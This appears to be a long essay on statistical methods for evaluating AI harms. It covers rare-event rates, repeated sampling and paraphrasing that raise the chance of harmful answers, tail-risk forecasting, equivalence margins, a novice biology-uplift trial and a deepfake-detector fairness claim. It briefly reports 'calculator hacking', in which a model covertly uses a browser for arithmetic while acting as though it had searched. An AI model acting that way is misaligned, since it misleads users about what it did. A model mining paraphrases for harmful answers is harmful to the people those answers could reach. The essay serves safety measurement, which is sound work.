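For some harms, only a small fraction of users are exposed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Out of 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million. If the share of them who receive a harmful response rose by one percentage point, 18,000 more people a week would receive one, but the share among all users would rise by only 0.0015 percentage points.

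An average over all users can therefore hide a large effect on a few. If the overall share rose by 0.01 points and the whole increase fell on these 1.8 million people, their risk would rise by nearly seven points. An evaluator who suspects this should sample this group's conversations separately.

### Repetition

A user who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

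1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per attempt, this comes to 63% over 10,000 attempts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Models with the same rate on a single answer can also differ over many samples. Qwen2.5-7B started at 1.6%, like Llama-3.1-8B, but reached only 63.9%.

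Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But only 17.9% of the requests had a flagged answer from Olmo, so if the judge is equally error-prone on every request, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. Mistakes at that rate could not account for Llama's 74%, unless Llama's answers are much harder to classify.

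Repetition magnifies a small difference only up to a point. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts rises from 63.2% to 66.7%. The difference grows from 0.001 to 3.5 percentage points, which is about the most that a 10% rise in the chance per attempt can add. Over 100,000 attempts, at least one success is almost certain at either rate.

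Rewording the request can matter far more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with one paraphrase. That paraphrase was the most harmful of the 25, and an estimate as low as 1 in 8 million is hard to check, but changes of several orders of magnitude were common.

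A rise from 0.10% to 0.11% on one wording would be indistinguishable from this background variation. But a safety evaluator can't dismiss the variation itself, because a persistent user can search the paraphrases for one that works.

### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

For some harms, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon, a single case may be enough to matter. The chance that any case occurs is then more useful than the average number of cases, and an evaluation that finds none may provide little information about that chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is about 0.003%. More generally, finding no cases in n samples is compatible with any rate up to about 3/n. A clean result on 100,000 samples is therefore compatible with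 up to about 30,000 cases in a billion responses.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. In a billion real conversations, it would happen about 100 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from smaller tests. They measure each query's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, even if it is tiny, and track how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They assume that the score −log(−log p) of the riskiest queries rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, and fit this line to the ten highest scores.

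Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a probability of about 1.7%, far higher than that of any query in the test.

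When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a danger is remote, but far too imprecise to detect a 10% rise. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because doing so takes little compute, but a model can convey the same information in many other ways. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the evaluators.

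Angell and colleagues estimate the probability for a single request more efficiently. They steer the model to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, sample k answers from it, and correct for the steering:

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the answer's probabilities under the original model and the unsafe version. Suppose 500 samples from the unsafe version include 100 harmful answers, each 2,000 times as likely under that version as under the original. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100/(500 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

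On the benchmarks tested, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights. If the unsafe version rarely gives the kinds of harmful answers the original would give, a small sample will usually underestimate the risk.

### Accumulation

Small differences can also add up within a task or from one model to the next. If an agent has a 0.10% chance of a harmful mistake at each of 100 steps, and the mistakes are independent, it makes at least one in 9.5% of tasks. At 0.11% per step, it does so in 10.4%. Fewer tasks will end in harm if later steps catch earlier mistakes, but the harm may be greater if later steps build on those mistakes.

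If ten successive releases each raised the rate of a harmful behavior by 10%, the final rate would be 2.6 times the original, even though no single increase looked alarming. This could happen if developers passed on biases by training each model partly on its predecessor's answers, or if they compared each release only with the one before. Comparing every release with a fixed early version would reveal the drift.

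The published rates show no such general pattern. Help with non-violent wrongdoing fell with every release, while hateful responses rose, fell and rose again. OpenAI tracks these behaviours and can correct them, so the figures are weak evidence about behaviours that nobody measures. Four releases are also too few to show a slow drift.

### Small differences that do not matter

Some differences are unimportant even when a model is widely used. GPT-5.4 produced hateful responses at a rate of 39.0 per 100,000 and engaged in "calculator hacking" at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. If the rate of calculator hacking doubled, it would do users little direct harm, though a developer might still want to know why training had produced the behaviour.

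Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the combined rate of nine kinds of disallowed content fell only slightly, from about 233 to 225 per 100,000, because sexual content became more common while hate, harassment and help with non-violent wrongdoing became less common. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether less of one harm makes up for more of another. If a model gives slightly more hateful responses in French and slightly fewer in German, the total may be enough for a policy on hate, but not for anyone concerned about fairness between the two groups of users.

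Other differences are smaller than the background variation. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes were between models. During these periods, OpenAI also updated its system prompts (the standing instructions that models receive), and users' requests may have changed. A small rise after a release is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused it. The harm to users is the same whatever the cause, but going back to the old model might not reduce it.

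Finally, a difference measured on test items may vanish or reverse in real use. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. On the prompts about sexual content, the failure rate fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.1 to 3.9% for GPT-5.2, but in production it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Over all releases, a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly in only 7 of them.

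Williams and colleagues got 12 of the 13 right by taking ordinary conversations with the previous model and having the new model write the next response. Their predictions of the rates were less accurate. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the true rate, and over all 20 behaviours they did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. More draws would not fix these errors, so a predicted rise of 10% would mean little even if it were highly significant.

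### Psychology's debate about small effects

Psychologists have had a similar argument about when small effects matter. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, call them the "indispensable foundation" of a cumulative science. Drawing on genetics, they argue that complex behaviour probably has many causes, each likely to have only a small effect. They warn that journals that demand large effects will reward inflated results and overlook the small effects that are most likely to be real. They also argue that small effects can have serious consequences over time or in a large population.

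*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) describes a correlation of .05 as very small for explaining a single event but "potentially consequential in the not-very-long run". For example, such a correlation could mean that one person has a 52.5% chance of success at each attempt and another has 47.5%. The difference is hardly noticeable on a single attempt, but after 1,000 attempts the first person has about a 99% chance of having more successes.

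Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) reply in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that this kind of accumulation needs evidence. They argue that researchers who study implicit bias have claimed its small effects build up without demonstrating this or specifying how it would happen. Many psychological measures are also too coarse to separate a small effect from measurement error, and even with perfect measures, researchers would still have to distinguish the effect from crud.

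Both sides discuss the finding that aspirin helps to prevent heart attacks, with a correlation of only .03. Primbs and colleagues repeat an objection by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who compared this finding to measuring the benefit of bulletproof vests in a population where hardly anyone gets shot. Suppose a vest lowers the risk of death after a shooting from 20% to 10%. Among people who are shot, h is 0.28. If only 1 person in 10,000 is shot, the risk of death in the whole population falls from 0.002% to 0.001%, and h is 0.003, even though the vest works equally well. Primbs and colleagues conclude that a small correlation in medicine is not evidence that small correlations in psychology matter, because psychologists rarely study groups in which most people could not benefit.

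Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worry that psychologists who used to dismiss small effects automatically now accept them the same way. Of the 48 citations they examined of the paper by Götz and colleagues, 31 used it to argue that some effect was important, and none considered why the effect might not be. They want researchers to state what would make an effect grow outside the study and what would make it shrink. It may shrink because people get used to a treatment, resist it, or return to their usual state afterwards. The treatment may also fail in a new population. When marriage programmes developed from research on middle-class couples were offered to poorer couples at eight sites in the United States, the results showed a benefit at one site, no effect at six and harm at one.

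The argument that small effects add up across many people is stronger for AI than for psychology. A psychologist has to assume that millions of people would respond like those in the study, whereas a developer already gives the same model to all its users. The model also doesn't get used to a prompt, as a person would. The comparison with aspirin fits AI safety better than most of psychology, because harmful responses are rare and standard effect sizes make any change in a rare outcome look tiny.

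A claim that a small difference between AI models matters for safety needs evidence. Users may learn to ignore a model's bad advice, filters may block harmful responses, and developers can fix a problem once they notice it. Someone who multiplies a difference measured on 20 test prompts by 1.2 billion users also assumes that the prompts represent what those users ask.

Crud is less of a problem in an experiment that changes only the prompt. It is still a problem when a developer compares two releases in production, because the users, their requests and the system prompts may also have changed.

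Measurement error may be an even greater problem here than in psychology, because the outcomes are so rare. OpenAI compares its search for conversations about mental health emergencies to screening for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A test that is wrong for 1% of healthy people would flag about 100 of them for every person who is ill. Suppose two versions of a model both give harmful responses 0.10% of the time, but the new version's style leads the grader to flag an extra 0.01% of harmless ones. The measured rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.11%, and sampling more responses would only estimate this false increase more precisely. To rule this out, someone has to read a sample of the flagged responses from both versions.

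### A trial with 153 novices

Measuring how much a model helps a person do something dangerous requires experiments on people, not just samples of the model's output, and those experiments remain small. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience carry out the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. A random half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

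The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, having no effect, or raising the rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would succeed, a ratio of 2.1. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.3. Both ratios lie inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out a relative effect as large as the one it was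 designed to detect.

So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the margin were set at a doubling, the result would be unresolved. An equivalence test would fail because the 90% interval, by a rough calculation, runs from 0.29 to 2.15, and a minimum-effect test would fail too.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, they fitted a model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with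 about an 86% probability of any benefit. This analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because they chose it afterwards, but it is a better guide to the likely size of the effect than the p-value of 0.76.

These figures don't show the limit of what current models can do, since the models in the trial are more than a year old and much less capable. A new trial would need far more people to settle the question. With a starting success rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 320 people per group. Detecting a relative increase of 10%, like the rise from 0.10% to 0.11%, takes about 23,000 per group, or 46,000 people in a laboratory for eight weeks. By comparison, 46,000 one-word answers from a small model cost about 46 cents at the price Acharyya and colleagues paid.

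## Choosing and justifying the margin

Researchers have to choose the margin because they can't derive it from the data. With a million draws, the difference between 12.0% and 12.4% was negligible at a margin of one percentage point but large enough to matter at a margin of 0.1 points. The choice of margin can therefore determine the conclusion. Researchers choose it in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption about what makes a difference matter.

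### A budget of incidents

For harm from a deployed model, an evaluator can decide how many extra incidents would be tolerable and divide by the exposure:

margin = tolerable extra incidents / exposure

Suppose a company's model has a billion conversations a month, and the company would accept up to 100 extra incidents a month from a new version. The margin is then 1 in 10 million, or 0.00001 percentage points.

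Only a rise in the rate would do harm, so the company needs just the upper half of an equivalence test. If both versions really have the same incident rate p, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

conversations from each version, where m is the margin. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 1.2 trillion per version. At the price Acharyya and colleagues paid for one-word answers from a small model, the test would cost about $25 million. At one cent per conversation it would cost about $25 billion. Live traffic would not be enough either, because at a billion conversations a month each version would take more than a century.

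The count of a rarer behaviour varies less from sample to sample, so the test needs fewer conversations:

| Base rate | Incidents a month already | Rise that 100 more would represent | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.2 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 12 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 100% | 120 million |

If the new version never shows the behaviour, about 30 million conversations would be enough. All these figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly flags one more harmless answer in 10 million from the new version than from the old, that error alone would be as large as the margin.

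The company can also start from the sample size it can collect and calculate the smallest margin it can test. With 100 million conversations per version, a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and 80% power, that margin is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11,000 extra incidents a month, which is more than a hundred times the budget. A sample large enough to make trivial differences significant in most experiments would still be far too small here.

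Knowing where incidents happen can reduce the sample the company needs. Suppose the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, but incidents occur only in the one conversation in 1,000 that touches on a certain subject. Within those conversations, which number a million a month, the rate is 1% and the margin is 1 in 10,000. The company then needs about 12 million conversations per version instead of 12 billion. This smaller sample is not enough if the new version also causes incidents in conversations that nobody thought to sample.

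For a catastrophe, the tolerable extra harm has to be expressed as a probability. Suppose 50 novices a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, 1 in 1,000 of these attempts would succeed without AI, and a regulator would tolerate an extra 0.1% chance per year that one succeeds. Over 50 attempts, that gives a margin of 1 in 50,000 per attempt, and testing it would take about 31 million people in each group. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total, and its assumed effect was a guess at how much AI would help, not a limit on how much help would be acceptable. A phrase such as "serious help to a novice" cannot serve as a margin until someone puts a number on it, and a number derived from the tolerable harm may be impossible to test directly.

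An incident budget assumes that all incidents are about equally bad and that the test conversations resemble real ones. It also assumes that 100 extra incidents a month are tolerable. Some people will dispute that, but a count of incidents is easier to judge than a margin of 0.00001 percentage points.

### Noticeable changes, expert opinion and convention

Some outcomes, such as a person's mood, do not come as countable incidents. For these, researchers can use an anchor-based method, which takes the smallest change that people notice as the margin. Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, apply it to a questionnaire about positive and negative feelings:

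1. People fill in the questionnaire on two occasions.
2. On the second occasion they also say whether they feel much less, a little less, equally, a little more or much more positive than before. This question is the anchor.
3. The researcher calculates how much the questionnaire score changed, on average, among those who answered "a little less" or "a little more".

If the scores of people who felt a little more positive had risen by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, that would be the margin for improvements.

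The method suits outcomes that are part of people's own experience. A developer could use it to find out how much friendlier a model has to become before users notice. It would be useless for a rise in harmful answers from 0.10% to 0.11%, because no user has enough conversations to detect the change. It would also miss a slow shift towards bad advice that users mistake for good advice.

Psychologists who study false memories have a similar difficulty, since people with a false memory are often unaware of it. In *Expert opinions on the smallest effect size of interest*, Riesthuis, Mangiulli and colleagues therefore asked 41 memory researchers how large an effect would have to be to matter in practice or for a theory. In one hypothetical experiment, people study ten lists of related words, such as piano, jazz and note, and may later wrongly remember a word that was not there, such as music.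 Half of them receive a therapy while recalling the words. The experts said how many extra false memories, out of a possible ten, would be enough to matter.

The panel reached no clear consensus. Many members accepted small differences or "any difference that leads to a p < .05", especially for theoretical purposes. Accepting any significant difference means testing against a null of exactly zero again. Riesthuis and colleagues consider the disagreement acceptable as long as researchers justify their choices. But a panel can only produce a useful margin if its members have some idea of the consequences, and psychologists may know no better than anyone else how many false memories it takes to mislead a court.

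Background variation can also serve as a margin. If irrelevant sentences shift a model's refusal rate by up to four points, a researcher may decide to ignore any effect of a test hint smaller than four points. This is sensible when she wants to know whether the hint affects refusals more than irrelevant text does. It is a poor standard for judging harm, because the least stable model gets the widest margin, yet a four-point drop in refusals would lead to as many extra harmful answers in an unstable model as in a stable one.

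When researchers have no better basis for a margin, they use convention. In psychology, this is usually Cohen's cut-offs for small, medium and large effects. Researchers also often use effects from earlier studies, but these show which sizes are typical, not which ones matter.

### Eight points in the CAP-IT trial

Medical researchers have the longest experience with margins. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that a cheaper, shorter or gentler treatment is not worse than the usual one by more than a chosen margin. They accept the possibility of a slightly worse outcome in return for those advantages.

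Bielicki, Stöhr and colleagues describe such a trial, CAP-IT, in *Effect of Amoxicillin Dose and Treatment Duration*. The trial enrolled 824 children with pneumonia at 29 hospitals in the UK and Ireland. It compared three days of the antibiotic amoxicillin with seven, and a lower dose with a higher one. A shorter course exposes children to less of the drug, which doctors want because heavy antibiotic use encourages resistant bacteria. The main outcome was whether a child needed more antibiotics for a respiratory infection within 28 days, and the margin was eight percentage points.

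In both duration groups, 12.5% of the children needed more antibiotics. The difference before rounding was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The upper limit was well below eight points, so the shorter course met the criterion.

A margin of eight points is generous. From a base of 12.5%, it would let the retreatment rate rise to 20.5%, which means retreating about one extra child in every 12 or 13. The margin was originally four points, when the researchers expected only 5% of children to need more antibiotics. After 227 children had enrolled, the overall rate was about 15%, and the committee monitoring the data recommended eight points. Bielicki and colleagues explain that eight was closer to the ten points that an American medical society recommends for pneumonia trials with death as the outcome. The society would allow up to 20 points for some other outcomes.

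The justification rests largely on convention, and a wider margin may also have been attractive because it requires a smaller sample. With a retreatment rate of 15%, a margin of eight points required about 800 children. A margin of four points would have required about 3,200 by the same formula.

A change of margin during a trial can look suspicious. The monitoring committee had access to results for each group, but the stated reason for the change was the overall rate, which does not show which treatment is doing better. The change made no difference to the comparison of durations, because its upper limit of 3.9 is also below the original margin of four. The upper limit for the comparison of doses was 4.0 after rounding, so we can't tell whether it was below the original margin.

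A trial can meet its margin on the main outcome overall and still miss it in a subgroup. Among children with severe pneumonia, 17.3% of those on the lower dose and 13.5% of those on the higher dose needed more antibiotics, and the upper limit for the difference was 10 percentage points. The trial therefore did not show, by its own margin, that the lower dose was good enough for these children. Coughs also lasted a median of 12 days after the short course and 10 after the long one, though this was one of many secondary comparisons and only just significant. Bielicki and colleagues advise readers to consider whether the margin is acceptable when they interpret the findings.

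### Two points for a deepfake detector

Resemble AI, which makes a detector for AI-generated speech, appealed to clinical margins to justify the margin in a test of its own product. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026), three of the company's researchers and one from Deutsche Telekom ran the detector on 10,240 recordings, half of them genuine. They compared its accuracy for men and women, older and younger speakers, eastern and western US states, and harmless and fraudulent messages. They declared two groups equivalent if the 99% interval for the difference in accuracy lay within two percentage points of zero.

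Every comparison passed, including two in which the interval excluded zero. Accuracy was 97.9% for men and 98.7% for women. It was 98.7% for speakers from the east and 97.7% for those from the west, a difference of 1.0 point with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The company concluded that the detector does not favour any demographic group.

Müller and colleagues defend the two-point margin by noting that it is four times as strict as CAP-IT's and stricter than those of two other large trials. But the trials concern different outcomes with different base rates, and relative to those rates the detector's margin is looser than CAP-IT's. The detector is wrong about 1.7% of the time, so a two-point rise would more than double its mistakes, while CAP-IT's eight points would have raised the retreatment rate by about two thirds.

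The detector made mistakes on 2.3% of recordings of western speakers and 1.3% of recordings of eastern speakers. The western rate is roughly three quarters higher, which amounts to 10,000 more mistakes per million recordings. Most of the detector's mistakes were real people flagged as fakes, which could matter a good deal to a caller whose bank uses it. The detector may still be a reasonable product, and the gap may come from the particular speakers in the sample. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every recording as independent although each speaker contributed several.

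The company also argues that a two-point margin is demanding, because some random splits of smaller subsets into halves of 1,280 recordings failed the test. This shows that the test is hard to pass with a small sample, not that a two-point gap is harmless. To justify the margin, the company would have to estimate how many calls it will screen and what happens to someone it wrongly flags.

### Margins chosen after the data

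Psychologists often give no reason for their margins. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, reviewed 42 articles that used minimum-effect tests and found 60 different margins. Researchers gave no justification for 17 of these, based 15 on effect sizes in earlier studies, and took six from benchmarks such as Cohen's. Riesthuis and Cribbie also cite a review of equivalence tests in which only 23 of 122 studies justified the margin.

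The researchers set 44 of the 60 margins before the study and six afterwards. For the other ten, the articles did not make the timing clear. In a minimum-effect test, a researcher who has seen the result would be tempted to choose a small margin so that her effect counts as important.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, set a margin late and clearly labelled it as such. They made steering vectors that change how often a model uses software tools for harmful requests, such as excluding job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They built each vector from examples of harmful behaviour, taken either from the model itself or from a compressed copy. They then tested whether the two kinds of vector had the same effect. The ordinary tests found no significant difference, and the researchers correctly did not treat this as evidence of equivalence.

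A reviewer suggested a margin of seven percentage points. All five comparisons passed, but Bonás and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They say they introduced the margin after inspecting the main results, and that nobody had independently established that a seven-point difference is negligible.

The study also reports the intervals, so readers can try other margins. The interval that extends furthest from zero runs from −5.5 to 1.8 points, so one comparison would fail with a five-point margin. The study used five points as the largest acceptable loss of accuracy on legitimate tasks when setting the steering strength. The seven-point margin is also larger than the whole estimated effect of steering in one of the models, Ministral-3-8B. The vectors changed that model's rate of harmful actions by about six points, so a difference large enough to cancel the effect would still have counted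 as negligible.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should often report an upper bound on the true effect, as Ferrara did, instead of testing against a fixed margin. If the error rate α is fixed in advance, the true effect lies below this bound with probability at least 1 − α, even though the bound is calculated from the data. In the example of 12.0% against 12.4%, with a million draws per condition, the bound on the increase at the 5% level is 0.48 percentage points.

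The guarantee fails if the researcher looks at bounds for many error rates and picks the one she likes. She might notice that the same data exclude an increase of 0.5 points at the 1.5% level, and report 1.5% as though she had planned it. To let researchers choose the error rate after seeing the results, Koobs and Koning replace the p-value with an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. If that hypothesis is true, an e-value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time.

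For the hypothesis that the true increase is at least Δ, a simple e-value is

e(Δ) = exp(λx − λ²/2), with x = (Δ − d)/SE

where d is the observed increase, SE its standard error and λ a positive number chosen in advance. The bound for an error rate α is the smallest Δ for which e(Δ) reaches 1/α. With λ at 2.45, the bound at the 5% level is d + 2.45 × SE, compared with d + 1.645 × SE in the ordinary method. In the example it rises from 0.48 to 0.51 points, a small price with a million draws.

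A researcher may now inspect the bounds for every α before choosing one. The guarantee is that the ratio of the actual probability of error to α, averaged over the values of α she might choose, is at most 1. Among the cases where she chooses a particular α, the error rate can still exceed that α.

Critics of data-dependent margins object that a test against such a margin succeeds by construction. One of them calculated that an identical repetition of the experiment would reject the same hypothesis only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that people should judge a bound by how useful it is for making decisions. If harm grows with the size of the effect, a reader can convert the bound into a limit on the harm. For example, an increase of at most 0.48 percentage points means at most 4.8 million extra cases in a billion conversations.

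Someone still has to decide whether that many cases are acceptable. Drug regulators require the margin to be set in advance, and Koobs and Koning cite 2025 draft rules from the European Medicines Agency that keep this requirement.

### Who should choose

Any margin contains a value judgement, which can be hard to see in a technical report. A claim such as "equivalent within two points" reflects both the detector's performance and the company's view of how many extra mistakes are acceptable. A company that profits from a product and also chooses the margin can set it wide enough to treat a harm as negligible, then use valid statistics to show that the harm falls within it.

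Testing against zero does not avoid the choice of a margin, because the sample size then acts as an unstated one. With 1,000 draws per condition and a base rate of 50%, a difference has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. A developer who doesn't want to find a problem can therefore run a small test and report no significant difference. Readers can criticize a stated margin more easily than one they have to work out from the number of draws.

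Publishing the estimate with its interval limits the damage from a bad margin. Parents who would accept five more retreatments per 100 children can conclude from CAP-IT that the shorter course is good enough, while those who would accept only three cannot. The CAP-IT researchers regarded the margin as important for designing the trial but less so for interpreting it. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and many readers will see only a headline such as "agnostic of content and demographics".

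The choice of margin is more credible if the people who make it do not profit from it. In CAP-IT, the data monitoring committee proposed the new margin, and a steering committee that included a representative of patients and the public supported it. AI developers could divide the work in a similar way. A developer can supply the exposure, because it knows how many conversations its model has and which kinds are risky. A regulator, or a panel that includes people who could be harmed, should decide how many extra incidents are tolerable. It should publish that limit and the reason for it before the test, and count the incidents from all later releases against the same limit.
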